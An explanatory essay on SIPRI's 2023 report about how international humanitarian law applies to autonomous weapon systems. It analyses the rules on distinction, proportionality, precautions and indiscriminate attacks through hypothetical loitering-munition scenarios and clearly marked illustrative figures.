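# SIPRI's 2023 report on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law

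## What is the report, and what law does it interpret?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. Most of its rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty that does not mention autonomous weapons, and government lawyers disagree about what the treaty requires of people who use them.

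In March 2023 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute for research on conflict and arms control, published *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a short report that sets out this disagreement. Laura Bruun, Marta Bo and Netta Goussac wrote it. Bruun had monitored reports of civilian casualties from airstrikes, Bo had completed a four-year research project on autonomous weapons and war crimes, and Goussac had worked as a lawyer for the Australian government and then for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes a standard commentary on the 1977 treaty. The report addresses three questions. How far does IHL permit people to rely on autonomous functions when they decide whom or what to attack? What does its ban on indiscriminate attacks prohibit in the design and use of AWS? And what does it require people to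 know, foresee and do to protect civilians?

### Why states wanted the law clarified

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The talks began in 2013, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. Boulanin writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the underlying question has always been whether the weapons call for new, legally binding rules. Delegations decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Human Rights Watch (2022), which favours a treaty, complained that proposals for one were repeatedly blocked despite majority support. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, delegations were still arguing two days into a five-day session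 about whether and how to hold it. By the end of July they had agreed on little more than to "intensify" their consideration of the proposals the following year.

States firmly agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones. This was the first of eleven guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019. The United Kingdom's *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, a statement to the 2023 session, observed that almost all of the proposals before the group shared this starting point. But the principle settles very little, because it doesn't specify how closely a commander must watch the weapon or how many hours ahead she may judge a target to be lawful.

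Several states therefore asked the GGE for more work on how the law applies. In March 2022, the United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) proposed that the group commission a manual stating authoritatively how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, much as the Tallinn Manual does for cyber operations and the San Remo Manual for war at sea. The suggested outline follows a weapon from political direction and research through testing, training and legal review to its use and the analysis afterwards. It consists mostly of questions, such as what fail rate is acceptable, whether a weapon that learns needs a second legal review, and where human control must be present.

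Delegates discussed a rival paper the same week, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2* from the disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will. In that paper, *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Argentina and nine other states proposed that the GGE write down the common ground on limits that uphold IHL and then recommend negotiations on a binding instrument.

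Bruun and colleagues fairly cite both papers as evidence that states wanted the law clarified, but the two camps hoped for opposite results. Boulanin counts the British paper among those that start from the premise that existing IHL is sufficient, and the Roadmap among those that start from the premise that it is not. A closer reading of the law could help either side, by showing that the present rules already cover the dangerous cases or that they leave some uncovered.

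### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system. Bruun and colleagues' working definition is a weapon that identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The definition depends on which tasks the machine performs alone, not on how sophisticated it is overall. It therefore excludes a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself if a person must choose the target and approve the strike, but includes a much cruder device that finds and hits its target unaided. The force need not be lethal. Argentina and nine other states characterise the weapons in nearly the same terms, so the wording does not obviously favour one camp.

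Loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead and circle over an area until they have a target, show how small the difference can be between an autonomous weapon and one under human control. Their operators usually approve each strike, but the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that the Ukrainian army uses some that apply force without human approval in the last stage of operation.

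Bruun and colleagues identify three distinctive features of an AWS. First, it works from a target profile, a preprogrammed set of indicators that its sensors and software can recognise. A tank's profile might include a certain shape and heat. Second, the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the use of force, because it fires when something matches the profile. The user therefore makes part of the decision earlier than with a traditional weapon. Third, the system by default needs no human input to select or attack a target, even if an operator is watching and can override it. An earlier SIPRI report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), had already described the first two features. The 2023 report adds the third, which is useful because it makes clear that a weapon still counts as an AWS when a human supervisor can stop it.

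The people who configure and send out an AWS therefore may not know exactly what it will strike, or where, when and in what circumstances. Most of the legal difficulty starts with this uncertainty, because the rules on attacks depend heavily on what people know, expect and decide.

### The four rules

Most of the analysis relies on four rules in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them, in which a commander sends a loitering munition, programmed to find and strike tanks by itself, to search a valley for two hours.

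The principle of distinction (Articles 48 and 51) obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection once they are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture). Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is military by nature, but a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, so it may have stopped being one by the time a weapon programmed to hit it arrives.

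Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, meaning those of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An attack can therefore break the rule because of the weapon's design or because of how the weapon is used. A munition that could not distinguish tanks from tractors would fail because of its design. One that could distinguish them might still violate the ban if the commander released it without knowing what was in the target area.

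Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol classes such an attack as indiscriminate, and it does not quantify "excessive". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, whatever the actual outcome. This makes the test hard to apply for the commander in the example, because she does not know which tank the munition will find and so cannot know whether a bus full of refugees will be next to it. She has to make her judgement for the whole valley and the whole two hours.

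Article 57, on precautions in attack, turns these prohibitions into positive duties. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from the attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent, which is a serious omission when nobody is watching the weapon.

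By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but some important military powers had not. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Alongside the Protocol's articles, Bruun and colleagues list the matching rules of customary IHL from the ICRC's database. Customary law is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, so the analysis largely applies to states outside the Protocol too.

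### How the authors worked

The report draws its evidence from papers submitted to the GGE, mostly by states, and from a workshop that SIPRI held in Stockholm on 10–11 November 2022. Bruun and colleagues count 27 legal experts at the workshop from states, international organisations and academia, though SIPRI gave the figure as 30 in its notice of the event and the acknowledgements name 25. The experts met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

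Because the workshop was closed and remarks were unattributed, a government's legal adviser could speak freely without committing her government, but nobody outside the room can check what was said. About ten footnotes in the report cite only the workshop, and some twenty more cite it alongside published documents. One of those ten supports the claim that lawyers have traditionally read "a specific military objective" to mean one person or object, and the reader cannot trace that claim to any named lawyer. Statements such as "states seem to agree" also rely partly on unattributed remarks, and a legal adviser's remarks in a closed workshop do not necessarily represent her government's position.

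Bruun and colleagues also cite no papers from Russia or China, although both countries submitted one to the GGE in 2022. They cite American and British papers repeatedly, along with papers from Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and several coalitions. Outside the texts that the GGE adopted by consensus, the agreement they find is therefore only among states whose papers they cite or whose lawyers came to Stockholm. They also acknowledge that space limited the number of participants, that some smaller governments could not make a legal adviser available, and that the discussion took place in English.

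Even so, the participants disagreed on most of the points the report covers, which suggests they weren't chosen for being like-minded. Their disagreements are also more reliable findings than their agreements, because a few dissenting experts are enough to show that a question is open, but anonymous experts can't show that states agree, however many there are.

The British Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office funded the project about eight months after British diplomats had asked the GGE for very similar work. Little in the text suggests that Britain, which is content with existing law, used the project to keep attention on that law. The report presents the case for new rules alongside the British view and does not choose between them. SIPRI had also already studied the same body of law in 2021, with Dutch, Swedish and Swiss funding.

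### What the authors left out, and what came before

Bruun and colleagues analyse only existing IHL, not the other bodies of law that apply to AWS, and they consider ethics only where states read it into IHL. They also leave out legal advice to armed forces, the repression of violations, and the conduct of legal reviews, which Article 36 of the Protocol requires when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The omission of legal reviews is the most noticeable, since a state normally decides during the review whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

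Two earlier SIPRI reports cover some of this ground. Boulanin and colleagues (2021), whose report includes a chapter on legal reviews, concluded that lawful use presupposes that people can foresee a weapon's effects, keep its operation within the law and trace the results back to someone responsible, but that IHL gives no general answer to how much human involvement this takes. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) examined when a state bears responsibility for a violation involving an AWS and when an individual is guilty of a war crime. They left open, among other issues, what standards of knowledge and care the law expects of users, as the Asser Institute (2022) noted in its summary. Their 2023 post on the ICRC's blog, *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*,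 argues first that violations will remain hard to recognise until it is clearer what IHL permits, requires and prohibits.

Bruun and colleagues used those three verbs in their subtitle. The 2021 report ended with a list of legal questions for states to answer. The 2023 report sets out, rule by rule, the answers that states and experts had begun to give. Where these answers conflict, Bruun and colleagues propose that states test them on concrete scenarios.

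## How much may be left to the weapon, and what must people know and do?

All the lawyers at SIPRI's Stockholm workshop accepted that autonomous weapons may add to human decisions to use force but may not replace them. Neither treaties nor customary law stops a commander from using software to gather or check the information behind a targeting decision, or to carry out part of that decision. According to Bruun and colleagues, states also seem to agree that this reliance has a limit, but they disagree about where it lies. Much of the disagreement is about how close in time to the strike a person's judgement must be.

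In a hypothetical example that is not from the SIPRI report, a commander activates a group of loitering munitions at 06:00 to search 100 square kilometres for enemy armoured vehicles. According to her intelligence, an armoured unit is in the area and few civilians are near it. At 08:40 one of the munitions finds a vehicle that matches its target profile and strikes it. The commander made her decision two hours and forty minutes earlier, and nobody has approved this particular strike.

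### Four reasons for a limit

Participants at the workshop often argued that some rules address people. Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which excludes software. This settles who must take precautions but not when, since the commander in the example did plan and decide, at 06:00. The argument is weaker for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. Bruun and colleagues note that the matching customary rule is in the passive voice, so it names nobody. Even so, the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the GGE, states that the rules impose duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, and none on machines.

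Participants also argued that machines cannot answer for violations. If a strike reflects no human decision, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for it. States accept this in principle, but Bo and colleagues found that the policy debate had paid little attention to how it would work in practice. Responsibility is hardest to establish under criminal law. Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people involved had neither intent nor knowledge. But the need for accountability doesn't rule out an early decision either, since a state could hold the commander to account for what she decided at 06:00.

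The argument from context bears more directly on timing. A number of states and the ICRC hold that central rules call for judgements about values and particular situations that nobody can reduce to numbers or technical indicators, such as whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities or whether harm to civilians would be "excessive". Workshop participants gave most attention to the rule that attackers must presume a person to be a civilian in case of doubt. Engineers might program a weapon to hold its fire when its confidence is low, but most or all of the participants thought that this should be an extra safeguard and that people should still make the evaluation. This view assumes that a judgement stays valid only if someone makes it reasonably close in time to the attack, an assumption that also appears in a 2021 GGE chair's summary. Even if the commander's estimate of civilian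 harm is sound at 06:00, it may be worthless by 08:40 if villagers have moved onto the road that the armoured vehicles are using.

Some states and the ICRC also appeal to the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Under this clause, which Article 1(2) of the Protocol repeats, people in war remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers their case. Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that fully autonomous weapons would fail on humanity because they cannot apply compassion or human judgement, and on conscience because experts and the public widely oppose them. Other states do not read the clause as a limit on autonomy, and the workshop participants did not resolve the matter. The clause is in any case a poor source for a precise rule, since the commander could not use it to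 decide whether two hours and forty minutes is too long.

### The American and British reply

The United States and the United Kingdom accept that decisions to use force must reflect human agency and that people must remain accountable. They argue that this does not require a decision at the moment of engagement, because a person can exercise judgement well in advance if the technology and circumstances allow. Some states add that the person has no general duty to stay in control of the weapon until impact.

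The United States supports this with cases in which a commander activates a weapon without knowing its specific targets. Examples are using an active protection system, which automatically shoots down incoming rockets or missiles, and laying anti-tank mines across a mountain pass, which can be lawful. By the same reasoning, the commander in the example respects distinction if she intends to hit only military objectives and the munitions select them reliably enough. She respects proportionality if she judges beforehand that the risk to civilians is not excessive.

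The comparison with mines is fair, but it also supports critics of autonomous weapons. A minefield stays in one known place, whereas the munitions roam over 100 square kilometres. States wrote a separate CCW protocol for mines rather than relying on the general rules, and critics want a similar step for autonomous weapons. The United States nevertheless maintained in 2024 that IHL already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations.

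The second part of the reply is that autonomy may improve compliance. Software could help a commander estimate civilian losses or identify gaps in her information. The United States suggests that a system able to pick out enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminate than a minefield or artillery fire, so using it could even count as a legally required precaution. Several workshop participants pointed out a drawback, which is that users would have to express in numbers the value they give to different factors, ultimately including civilian lives. Britain also argues that military necessity permits autonomous functions that serve a legitimate military purpose, unless IHL prohibits them for another reason. This argument adds little, because the dispute is about whether IHL prohibits them.

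Bruun and colleagues usefully ask states to specify whether each limit is legal or merely technical. The arguments from accountability and from the wording of Article 57 are legal, so better software would not weaken them, but they don't settle the timing. The Martens Clause argument is also legal, if one accepts its reading of the clause. The argument from context involves both kinds of limit. Better recognition could fix a munition's inability to tell a fighting soldier from a surrendering one, but it would not be enough if "excessive" means that a person must weigh lives against military gain.

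Bruun described the same split in *Autonomous weapon systems*, a 2021 post on the ICRC's blog. Some states saw no legal problem with delegating tasks as long as the effects are lawful, while others held that the whole process of applying force must reflect human agency. The Protocol's wording partly supports the second group, because harm that "may be expected" presupposes somebody who expects it. But the Protocol does not say how long that expectation remains valid.

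### Are people better judges?

Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that autonomous weapons will in time comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have. Those who want a human decision close to the strike usually assume that people make such decisions tolerably well, which Heller disputes. In Heller's view, critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and feels no fear or anger. Psychological research shows that biases, emotions and physical limits badly distort human decisions, above all in combat.

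Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that no critic they know of relies on such an ideal soldier. They argue that the law was written for flawed humans, and doubt that programming a system in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. They also show that some of Heller's technical evidence is weak. The 94.78 per cent figure for object recognition comes from a company's own material, and the figure of nearly 95 per cent for detecting guns comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls. Bo objects that nobody has adequate statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's, and that many states already team people with military AI, which makes human and machine errors hard to separate.

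Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, narrows the claim by arguing that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers would. Weapons may meet that standard soon at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. Heller adds that IHL mostly relies on visible signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, which a machine could learn to recognise. This argument is strong on distinction, though Heller concedes that some cases of direct participation in hostilities will still need human judgement. It is much weaker on proportionality, because no visible sign shows that harm is excessive.

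Still, the critique exposes a weakness in requiring a human decision at 08:40, because the person may give it little thought. Bo cites a press report on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes human targets, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Someone who approves strikes that quickly decides shortly before each strike but exercises hardly any judgement.

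### What the user must know

A commander who decides early needs good information, because she may have no chance to correct herself. The workshop participants thought that the user of an AWS should be aware of at least six things:

- the categories of people or objects that the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation
- the factors that influence whether and when it strikes
- anything in the environment that could affect how it functions
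- how and when she can interact with it
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of errors, malfunctions and misidentified targets

For the commander in the example, this would include whether the target profile also fits a tracked excavator, whether dust degrades the sensors, and whether she can call off a munition that has begun its dive. Several participants thought it neither legally nor practically feasible to require deep knowledge of the programming, but she arguably needs some. One participant distinguished algorithms that describe the past from those that recommend actions, and said a user must understand how the latter work to foresee their effects. A munition that acts without her confirmation seems to require at least as much understanding.

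IHL requires the commander to decide in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. It does not require certainty, which no commander could achieve. It is less clear how much doubt the law tolerates. Some states and experts propose that the user must be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of the effects. Others, including the United States, keep to the general standard of a good-faith assessment. The choice of standard could determine whether the commander launches the munitions. If her information is poor, she might satisfy the good-faith standard by weighing it honestly, whereas a certainty standard would oblige her to wait. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt about a target obliges the commander to seek more information. That is hard to apply at 06:00, because she has no particular vehicle to assess.

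The good-faith standard does give some guidance. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) makes reliance on a machine's assessment of a target depend on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the user gives to other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. A search lasting several hours will often be less urgent than intercepting a rocket.

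States and experts appear to agree that an unintended strike, such as one on the excavator, does not violate IHL if it meets two conditions. It must result from a malfunction, error or mistake that nobody intended or foresaw, and the party must have taken due care to comply with the rules. The first condition is hard to reconcile with the list of required knowledge, because a commander who knows that the munitions misidentify one vehicle in fifty has foreseen that errors will happen, even if she cannot say which vehicle they will hit. Whether such a strike is lawful therefore depends mostly on the second condition, and nobody has settled whether the care must be "sufficient", "due" or "reasonable".

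States also use "accident", "malfunction", "technical error" and "unintended engagement" without clarifying whether they mean the same thing. Such loose terms make it easier to excuse carelessness because they can leave unclear whether the attackers took due care. For example, Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the United States described a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people as a "tragic incident", and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians as a "tragic mistake".

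### Who takes precautions, and when

In modern armed forces, several people usually plan and decide on an attack. The United States argues that they can divide the duties within a command, so that one commander decides whether a precaution is feasible and a unit delivers the warning. Involving more people may catch more mistakes, but each person may also assume that the fault lies elsewhere. Bo quotes two scholars, Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe this happening in ordinary airstrikes when the analyst who estimates casualties feels pressured by the commander and the commander trusts the analyst's information. Autonomous weapons add programmers and testers to this chain.

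Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, including the military advantage, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the other weapons available. States disagree on whether the duty to take precautions always requires human involvement while the weapon applies force. Those that think it does cite the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful, which seems to require someone to be watching. The 1987 commentary gives them some support by calling for greater caution when the attacker cannot see the objective directly.

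Germany, by contrast, has argued that people need not intervene or exercise physical control at all times. In its view, it is enough for them to have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon, once activated, will act foreseeably and fully in line with the law, the rules of engagement and their intentions. On this view, the weapon may even deactivate itself. Self-deactivation would protect civilians only in situations that the designers anticipated and the sensors can detect.

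Participants disagreed about whether safeguards built in at the design stage count as precautions. Some thought that developers must preserve the ability to stop a weapon, because the duty to cancel an attack would mean little if nobody could do so. Others regarded a fail-safe as simply a feature of the weapon, which the commander considers when choosing the means of attack, and would allow a weapon without one in some limited circumstances. The first group can also appeal to the duty of constant care, which covers military operations as a whole and so begins before any particular attack. It remains unclear whether that duty applies as early as the design stage.

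### The commander at 06:00 and at 08:40

Applied to the loitering munitions, the main readings make different demands.

| Reading | At 06:00 | At 08:40 |
|---|---|---|
| A person must judge close to the strike | The commander makes a provisional assessment and ensures that someone can watch and stop the munitions | Someone checks the vehicle and its surroundings, and stops the strike if it would be unlawful |
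| "Sufficient assurance" (Germany) | She satisfies herself that the munitions will act foreseeably, lawfully and as she intends | She need not intervene if her assurance was sound; a munition may abort by itself |
| Good-faith judgement in advance (United States) | She weighs the risk to civilians across the whole area and search period, and takes feasible precautions | She need not assess the vehicle afresh, but must act on any warning that reaches her in time |

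The meaning of "attack" complicates all three, because many of the duties apply to an attack. Under Article 49 of the Protocol, any violent act against the enemy, even a defensive one, is an attack. The earliest plausible start of the attack is soon after 06:00, when the munitions begin comparing what they sense with the target profile, and the latest is the strike at 08:40. Some workshop participants held that "every shot is an attack", in which case a second strike at 08:50 would need its own assessment. The United States replies that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all.

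A broad definition of "attack" lets one assessment cover many strikes. If the definition had no outer limit, the commander could assess a week of strikes at once, and the duty to reconsider would lose most of its force. But the American point about activation could also count against an early assessment. If no attack has begun at 06:00, her assessment then is only planning, and someone could fairly ask what she did to keep it up to date.

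Suppose villagers reach the road at 08:10. If the law requires a judgement close to the strike, someone must check who is near the vehicle before letting the munition hit it. Under the good-faith reading, much depends on whether the commander could have expected traffic that morning and whether she could feasibly watch the road. If she had a drone overhead and a working abort command, she would have had to use both. If the enemy had unexpectedly jammed her link, she might have met every duty, in which case the villagers' deaths would not violate the law.

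She could avoid much of this difficulty by searching one valley for fifteen minutes instead of 100 square kilometres for most of the morning, though she would be more likely to miss the armoured vehicles. A judgement made at 06:00 is much less likely to be out of date by 06:15 than by late morning, and the ICRC proposed limits on duration and area in 2021 partly for that reason.

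## Which autonomous weapons, and which uses of them, are already unlawful?

How long and how widely a weapon searches also matters under the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers both weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and indiscriminate uses of otherwise lawful weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, government lawyers judge a weapon's nature in a legal review by considering what the payload does and how far its effects reach, whether the weapon can deliver it against a specific target, and what the armed forces intend to use the weapon for. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2026), the ICRC's current legal position, sets a fairly strict test by requiring that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. If one lawful use were enough, almost any weapon would pass, since even a munition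 that attacks every vehicle it finds would harm no civilians in an empty desert.

Few weapons fail legal review for being indiscriminate by nature. The 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I says that whether an attack is indiscriminate usually depends on how the attacker uses the weapon, and gives bacteriological weapons as an exception. Several experts at the Stockholm workshop therefore told Bruun and colleagues that the ban on indiscriminate use provides most of the protection, especially for AWS, whose behaviour depends so much on their surroundings. A reviewing lawyer can study the munition and its test results, but not the conditions in which a commander will later use it. The drawback is that much of the law's protection then depends on the commander, who has less time than the lawyer and perhaps less technical help.

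### One tank, or any tank?

Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate unless the attacker directs it at "a specific military objective". The Protocol defines "military objective" but not "specific", and Bruun and colleagues found no guidance on the term in the commentaries. The workshop participants agreed only that a specific military objective is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission".

On the broad reading, a "specific military objective" can be a class of objectives, so a commander may launch a munition programmed to attack any tank it finds, provided it can distinguish tanks from other objects. On the narrow reading, the phrase means one person or object that the attacker has identified. The same munition would then be unlawful, because the commander has not identified a particular tank when she launches it.

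The narrow reading would outlaw nearly every AWS, including naval systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that Phalanx entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and that more than twenty other states adopted it. The sailors who switch it on do not choose the individual missiles it fires at. Even the ICRC, which wants strict new rules, cites such systems as examples of how armed forces already limit autonomous weapons.

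The broad reading has the opposite weakness, because a class can be defined as widely as anyone likes. "Enemy tanks in this valley" is fairly specific, but "military vehicles" is much less so. Supporters of the broad reading also speak of a "specific target group", which may be narrower than a class. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy, which Sari quotes, uses that phrase for groups that an operator has selected, and treats the weapons that attack them as only semi-autonomous. A column of tanks that a drone has photographed would be such a group, but all the tanks that might turn up in the valley probably would not be.

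Some workshop participants supported the narrow reading with Article 51(5)(a), which forbids "an attack by bombardment" that treats "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" as one. The rule applies only in a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians. The typical case is an air force that flattens a whole district because it contains a barracks and a fuel depot. A munition that strikes tanks one at a time in open country does not do this, because it does not attack the ground between them.

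Article 51(5)(a) restricts the commander more in a town. If she treated twelve tanks parked in different streets as a single objective and released a swarm over the whole town, she would come close to violating it. But her fault would be lumping the tanks together, which she could avoid by treating each as a separate objective. The article therefore supports a limit on area attacks among civilians, but it gives little support to the idea that an attacker must always identify one object before launch.

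Sari's position falls between the two readings, though it concerns the duty to verify targets under Article 57. The operator chooses a category and the machine finds a member of it, so neither makes the whole selection. But the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon is about to hit, and the operator can't fully discharge it at activation. On this view, the commander may launch her munitions against tanks as a class, but each tank a munition finds must still be checked. The ICRC instead expects users to assess all possible strikes in advance, which is feasible only if they keep the number of possible outcomes small.

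### Effects that nobody can limit or foresee

A weapon is also unlawful if its user cannot limit its effects. Users cannot limit the effects of bacteriological weapons, for example, because disease spreads. With an AWS, the more likely cause would be a design that kept the user from limiting where, when or against what it strikes. States agree that users must be able to foresee a weapon's behaviour in order to limit it. Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2021 that using an AWS whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires "would be unlawful", but that using one whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee "would most likely be unlawful". The difference is justified because Article 51 does not mention predictability. Lawyers infer that requirement from the need to aim a weapon and limit its effects.

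Bruun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unpredictability. Technical unpredictability means that a system may not perform as it did in testing or on its training data. For example, a munition that recognised tanks well on a dry range may fail in snow. User unpredictability means that the person using the system cannot foresee its likely effects. A munition might behave the same way every time and still surprise a commander who did not know that its target profile also fits some tractors. Engineers can reduce technical unpredictability with better testing, but user unpredictability also depends on training and on what the commander knows about the area.

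The workshop participants agreed that IHL prohibits a weapon that is "predictably unpredictable", and several gave the example of one that "targets everything that moves". This agreement has little practical value, because hardly any army would want such a weapon. The example also fits the description poorly, because the weapon's behaviour is predictable. It is unlawful because its users cannot direct it at a military objective.

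They disagreed about systems that keep learning after deployment. At least a handful thought such weapons inherently indiscriminate, because the system that attacks is no longer the one reviewers tested. A few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if reviewers had tested the learning capability itself. Much may depend on what the weapon can learn. A munition that learns to fly around jamming but can't alter its target profile seems much easier to defend as lawful than one that can change what it identifies as a tank.

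The ICRC takes the stricter view that weapons based on machine learning are likely to be indiscriminate by nature if their functioning can change during an attack, or if they form complex swarms whose behaviour users can predict only in terms of probabilities. It applies the same reasoning to "black box" systems whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using them to blind firing. Probabilistic behaviour is not by itself a strong reason to call a weapon indiscriminate, because artillery shells also scatter, and gunners know roughly how far. The danger of a learning system is that its errors may move outside the range anyone has measured.

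The demand for explanation is also open to question, because a user might predict a weapon's behaviour well from thousands of tests without being able to explain it. But test results are reliable only for conditions like those tested, and the enemy will try to change the conditions. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and other countermeasures make AWS less reliable in war than in peacetime.

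Participants also disagreed about how much the user must foresee. Some thought it enough to know the type of target and the area in which the weapon may strike it, while others thought the user must also know when and where each strike will happen. The United States takes the first view, arguing that a commander need not know the specific targets when activating the weapon. According to Bruun and colleagues, it accepts some uncertainty about time and place as long as the weapon keeps to its target profile and to an area fixed beforehand.

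IHL sets no numerical threshold for how predictable a weapon must be or how accurately it must recognise targets. A reviewing lawyer can therefore reject an extreme case but has no fixed standard for judging the rest. At least a few participants doubted that unpredictability alone could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, because how much is acceptable depends on where the weapon is used.

### The same weapon in two valleys

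A hypothetical example shows why a general threshold would be hard to set. Suppose that the commander's loitering munitions recognise 95 per cent of tanks, mistake 2 per cent of tractors for tanks, and strike every vehicle they classify as a tank. Each vehicle in the valley passes their sensors once.

| Vehicles in the valley | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected strikes on tractors | Share of strikes that hit tractors |
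|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks and 200 tractors | 9.5 | 4 | about 30% |
| 10 tanks and 2 tractors | 9.5 | 0.04 | about 0.4% |
| No tanks and 200 tractors | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The munitions are equally accurate in all three cases. Engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent to bring the share in the first valley down to 0.4 per cent. A legal threshold strict enough for that valley would ban munitions that pose very little danger in the second. A commander who decides early has most reason to fear the third case, because the tanks may leave after she has launched the munitions.

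The first valley closely matches one of the ICRC's examples of an indiscriminate attack, in which the user activates an AWS against military vehicles, such as troop carriers, when she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. In the first valley, the commander should expect to destroy four tractors. In the second, the chance of hitting even one is about 4 per cent, so the attack may well be lawful if she has taken the feasible precautions. But an army that repeated that second mission a hundred times should also expect to destroy about four tractors. The ban on indiscriminate attacks does not obviously cover that total, because it applies to each attack separately.

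This assumes that the commander knows the error rates and roughly how many tractors there are. If she does not know whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike, the ICRC regards the attack as indiscriminate for that reason alone. Under this test, she could violate the ban even if the munitions happened to hit only tanks.

Several workshop participants recommended working out which uses are lawful by thinking of a triangle whose corners are the system, the user and the environment. Bruun and colleagues reproduce the triangle from a 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC. How the three corners interact affects how well the user understands the system, how aware she is of the situation and how predictable the weapon is in use. A weakness at one corner may be tolerable if the others make up for it. In the crowded valley, the commander could change the environment by waiting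 until the farmers have gone home, or change the user's part by having someone watch the video feed and stop wrong strikes.

She could also raise the confidence threshold that the munitions must meet before they strike. If they then identified 70 per cent of tanks and mistook only 0.1 per cent of tractors for tanks (again invented figures), the share of strikes on tractors would fall from about 30 per cent to 3 per cent, but two or three tanks would escape as a result.

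Limits on area and duration help partly because they reduce the number of tractors that the munitions scan. Bruun and colleagues found that states generally seem to agree on the need to limit the target area, and that some would confine AWS to uncluttered places such as the sea, the air or the countryside. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most AWS only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and a person who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons. Mines are the main exception. But states and experts have not agreed on a maximum area or duration, and a single limit would probably not suit both valleys.

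### Tanks, bridges and borrowed trucks

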